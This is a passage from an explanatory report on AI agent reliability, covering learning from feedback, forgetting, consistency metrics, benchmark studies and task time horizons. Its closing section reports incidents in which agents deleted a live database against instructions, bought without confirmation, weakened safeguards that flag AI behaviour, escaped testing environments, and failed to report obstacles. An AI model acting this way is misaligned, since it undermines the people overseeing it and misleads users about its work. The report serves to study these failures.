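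$$2.4\,(m + \log_2 N)$$

times. With 20 two-way quirks and five false reports, the limit rises from 20 mistakes to 60. That is worse, but the learner can recover. ACE's counts for each entry serve a similar purpose.

The harm from false feedback seems to depend on the kind of lesson. Ouyang and colleagues' judge identified success or failure correctly only 72.7% of the time, and simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar results. Advice like "check the identifier" does little harm even when it comes from a misjudged run. Zhang and colleagues found that false feedback did more harm in a task where the model sorts terms from financial documents into 139 categories. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when ACE learned from correct answers, but fell to 67.3% when it learned without them, probably because a wrong lesson about a category leads directly to wrong answers.

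Feedback can also be accurate but too sparse to show what went wrong. The example of the 20 quirks assumes that one failure reveals the remedy. If each quirk instead has five possible remedies and comes up five times, and the agent learns only whether a job passed, it could try four wrong remedies per quirk before finding the right one, and so fail 80 jobs out of 100. The Milford grant application is harder still, because a rejection might arrive months later with no indication of whether the visitor figure, the writing or the competition was to blame. An agent that had to draw a lesson anyway might conclude that the funder dislikes small museums. Asking the funder for comments would help more than a better learning algorithm.

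New training can damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated SEAL's model on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable" with methods he has helped develop. Until someone demonstrates this in large language models, developers can mix old examples into new training and retest old skills after every update. Storing lessons as text doesn't change the model's weights, and a person can read the lessons and delete a bad one. But an agent can lose its notes too, as the context collapse in Zhang and colleagues' case study shows.

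Learning also makes testing harder. A safety test before release examines the system as it is that day, and Epoch AI points out that a model that learns on the job could acquire dangerous abilities afterwards. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises the related concern that much technical alignment research assumes fixed weights. Ordinary reliability is harder to test for the same reason. If 500 customers each have an agent with its own memory, they have 500 slightly different systems, and something an agent learned from a malicious web page could affect it long after the page is gone. Developers could treat every change to the weights as a new version and retest it before use. Notes may change several times a day, so for those it is more practical to limit what an agent may write down and keep dated copies that a person can restore.

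## How reliable agents are now

An agent with the same model and instructions can approve a refund on Monday and refuse an identical request on Tuesday. Most benchmarks don't show this inconsistency because they report an average success rate, often from a single run of each task.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Consider two agents that both succeed in 90% of their runs. One has a 90% chance on every task. The other always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. Two measures tell them apart. For a task that an agent completes with probability $p$, pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do:

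$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

The table gives the average over all tasks for eight runs.

| Agent | One run | At least one of eight (pass@8) | All eight (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | nearly 100% | 43% |
| Always solves 90% of tasks, never the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The right measure of reliability depends on the job. If a proof checker can pick out a correct proof, mathematicians need only one good run in a thousand. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that for goals like scientific breakthroughs, any nonzero success rate can be transformative. But an airline whose agent handles the same kind of request thousands of times needs a high pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed.

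A few failures can lower pass^k a lot. If an agent succeeded in $c$ of $n$ recorded runs, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With five successes in six runs, only five of the 15 possible groups of four contain only successes, so pass^4 is 33%.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power don't rely on average performance to certify a system. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed their approach and divided reliability into four dimensions, with 12 measures in all:

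- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

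The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo (early 2024) to mid-2026 models such as GPT-5.5. They attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated airline's customers. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but an earlier audit found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed things like field names and date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. For τ-bench, a language model also searched the transcripts for violations such as changing a booking without permission or charging the wrong amount.

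| Measure | Result for newer models |
|---|---|
| Confidence matches the average success rate | Noticeably better |
| Rule violations | Much rarer, though wrong charges and refunds persist |
| Success despite failing tools or new formats | Near the maximum for most models, old and new |
| Success despite reworded instructions | Modestly better, with large differences between models |
| Same result on every run | Still low, with little improvement |
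| Higher confidence on successes than on failures | Better on τ-bench, but no better or even worse on GAIA |

Two of these measures concern confidence, and an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose an agent reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them. Its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't help a user decide which results to check.

The overall score combined consistency, robustness and predictability. Over the 24 months, it rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, though accuracy climbed steadily. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the project's online dashboard, lists the same findings and concludes that scaling up models won't be enough to make them reliable.

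### How much of the plateau is real

Part of the plateau probably comes from how the study measured consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share $\hat{p}$ of its runs at a task, its consistency score is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. Five successes in five runs score 1, but so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Ignoring the noise from having only five runs, an agent with a 10% chance of success on every task scores 0.64, the same as an agent with a 90% chance. A model could therefore improve from 10% to 90% without raising its consistency score, even though its pass^8 would rise from practically zero to 43%.

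This may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. But a small model that fails the same tasks every time also counts as consistent.

The test settings probably also put newer models at a disadvantage. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random word choice where they could, leaving only small variations from rounding and server load. Reasoning models don't allow this, so they ran with their normal randomness. The overall score also rewards taking the same steps at the same cost and in the same order, though the order may matter to an auditor and not to a customer waiting for a refund. Getting the same result makes up only a ninth of the score.

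Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on two benchmarks, using one scaffold for each. They acknowledge that the benchmarks cover little of what agents do and that another scaffold might give quite different results, and they plan to test products such as Claude Code. But their finding that agents often fail tasks they can solve doesn't depend on the scoring formula, because it also appears as a wide gap between pass@k and pass^k.

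They also answer the objection that reliability doesn't need separate study because a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. The objection is correct for a model that never fails, and it is nearly correct for one that almost never fails. For a given average success rate, pass^8 is lowest when the agent has the same chance on every task and highest when it always solves some tasks and never solves the others:

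| Average success | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

An agent that averages 99.9% accuracy has little room to be inconsistent, whereas one that averages 90% could fail the same tasks every time or different tasks on each run. Rabanser and colleagues reply that today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and will probably remain so because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. They add that a model with high accuracy on a benchmark can still fail when someone words the request differently. These are good reasons to study reliability now, but on any fixed set of tasks, inconsistency should largely disappear as models improve.

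### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Newer models show signs of this on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, most from the second half of 2026, on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, an original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times, without tools.

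The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% on the strictest measure, which required four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, 16 in all. The table shows some of the 18 models, and its first three columns of figures give the averages for single questions.

| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
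|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's results hardly vary between tries. Its chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries is only 0.4 percentage points higher than its chance of getting it right all four times. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the gap is 31 points. The gap shrank from 3.1 points to 0.4 between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 9.2 to 3.8 between the two versions of Claude Fable. On these questions, at least, more capable models have become much more consistent from run to run.

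GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors are mostly on a small number of questions it gets wrong every time, even when it answers close variants correctly. Voting can't correct these errors, and different models often share them. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question.

Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging directions, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. When Kelly and colleagues let models write out more reasoning, most became more reliable on text and symbols but improved much less on pictures. On the strictest measure, Gemini 4 Carbon gained 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions and 3 on visual ones. A robot or a program that operates websites through screenshots could therefore be much less reliable than an agent that works with text.

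The figures exaggerate how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also don't show that people are more reliable. People got 91% of the original questions right on a single attempt, but the researchers had already removed any question that fewer than three of four people solved. Nobody tested how consistently a person would answer all four versions four times each.

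### Longer tasks, with and without a clear answer

The length of tasks that agents can handle has grown very quickly. In METR's November 20 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year, whereas METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months.

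An agent with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). If the same ratio holds now, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their exact length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

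Models do less well on tasks that have no quick, clear check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving on these kinds of tasks too. METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests a year ago and now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

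Figures from a workplace are lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes estimates of how often coding agents finish the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for tasks finished without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
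|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so part of the rise since March might not come from better models.

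On METR's curve, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete roughly 90% of three-hour tasks, about twice the rate OpenAI found. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, and according to Newsroom America, people disagree about what the gap means. It probably exists partly because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic score, while a request from a colleague may leave out something important. An agent that needed one clarification presumably didn't count as finishing unaided. Automatic scoring can also overstate success. In March 2026 METR reported that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

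OpenAI's figures don't support a constant hazard rate, under which doubling the length of a task would have reduced the success rate from 46% to 21%. The actual rate was 35%. Some tasks are probably much easier for agents than others of the same length, as in METR's data, and researchers may also give agents only long tasks that seem suitable.

### Fast-growing horizons and slow-growing consistency

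Agents' horizons can grow quickly while their consistency hardly changes, because they keep taking on tasks they previously couldn't do. An agent that always fails a 16-hour task is perfectly consistent by the Princeton measure. When a better model completes that task a third of the time, its horizon is longer but its results on the task are less consistent.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose an agent's chance of succeeding at a task of length $t$ is $1/(1+t/h)$, where $h$ is its 50% horizon, and $h$ grows from one hour to ten. The consistency columns use the Princeton formula.

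| Task length | Success, $h$ = 1 hour | Consistency | Success, $h$ = 10 hours | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 0.36 | 98% | 0.90 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 0.00 | 91% | 0.67 |
| 4 hours | 20% | 0.36 | 71% | 0.18 |
| 16 hours | 6% | 0.78 | 38% | 0.05 |
| Average | 39% | 0.37 | 75% | 0.45 |

The horizon grows tenfold and average success nearly doubles, but the consistency score rises only from 0.37 to 0.45. The score rises on the two shorter tasks and falls on the two longer ones. Average pass^8 increases from 4% to 34%. Real agents are more consistent than this one, as GPT-5's results on METR's two-hour tasks showed, so the effect is probably smaller in practice.

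The tests also cover different kinds of work. METR's time horizons come mainly from software tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because a program can check the answers. Web research, which GAIA tests, and customer service, which τ-bench tests, have probably benefited less.

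A company that gives agents the same two-hour job every month should see each new generation fail at it less often. But consistency may not improve for a company that always assigns the longest job agents can sometimes finish, because it switches to a harder job as soon as they get good at the current one.

### Rare failures and unreported ones

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. They cite two incidents from 2025. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

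Agents have caused more incidents since. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in an incident report released on October 20, 2026, that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments.

These incidents don't show how often agents cause serious harm, because nobody publishes the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. They do show that telling an agent not to do something doesn't reliably prevent it. Permissions enforced by the scaffold don't depend on the model following instructions, but they work only if the agent can't change the scaffold, which is why agents that weaken safeguards are dangerous.

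Other failures go unnoticed because the agent doesn't report a problem. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. If the Milford agent couldn't open the museum's annual report and took a visitor figure from somewhere else, the user would need to know that before relying on the grant application. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.
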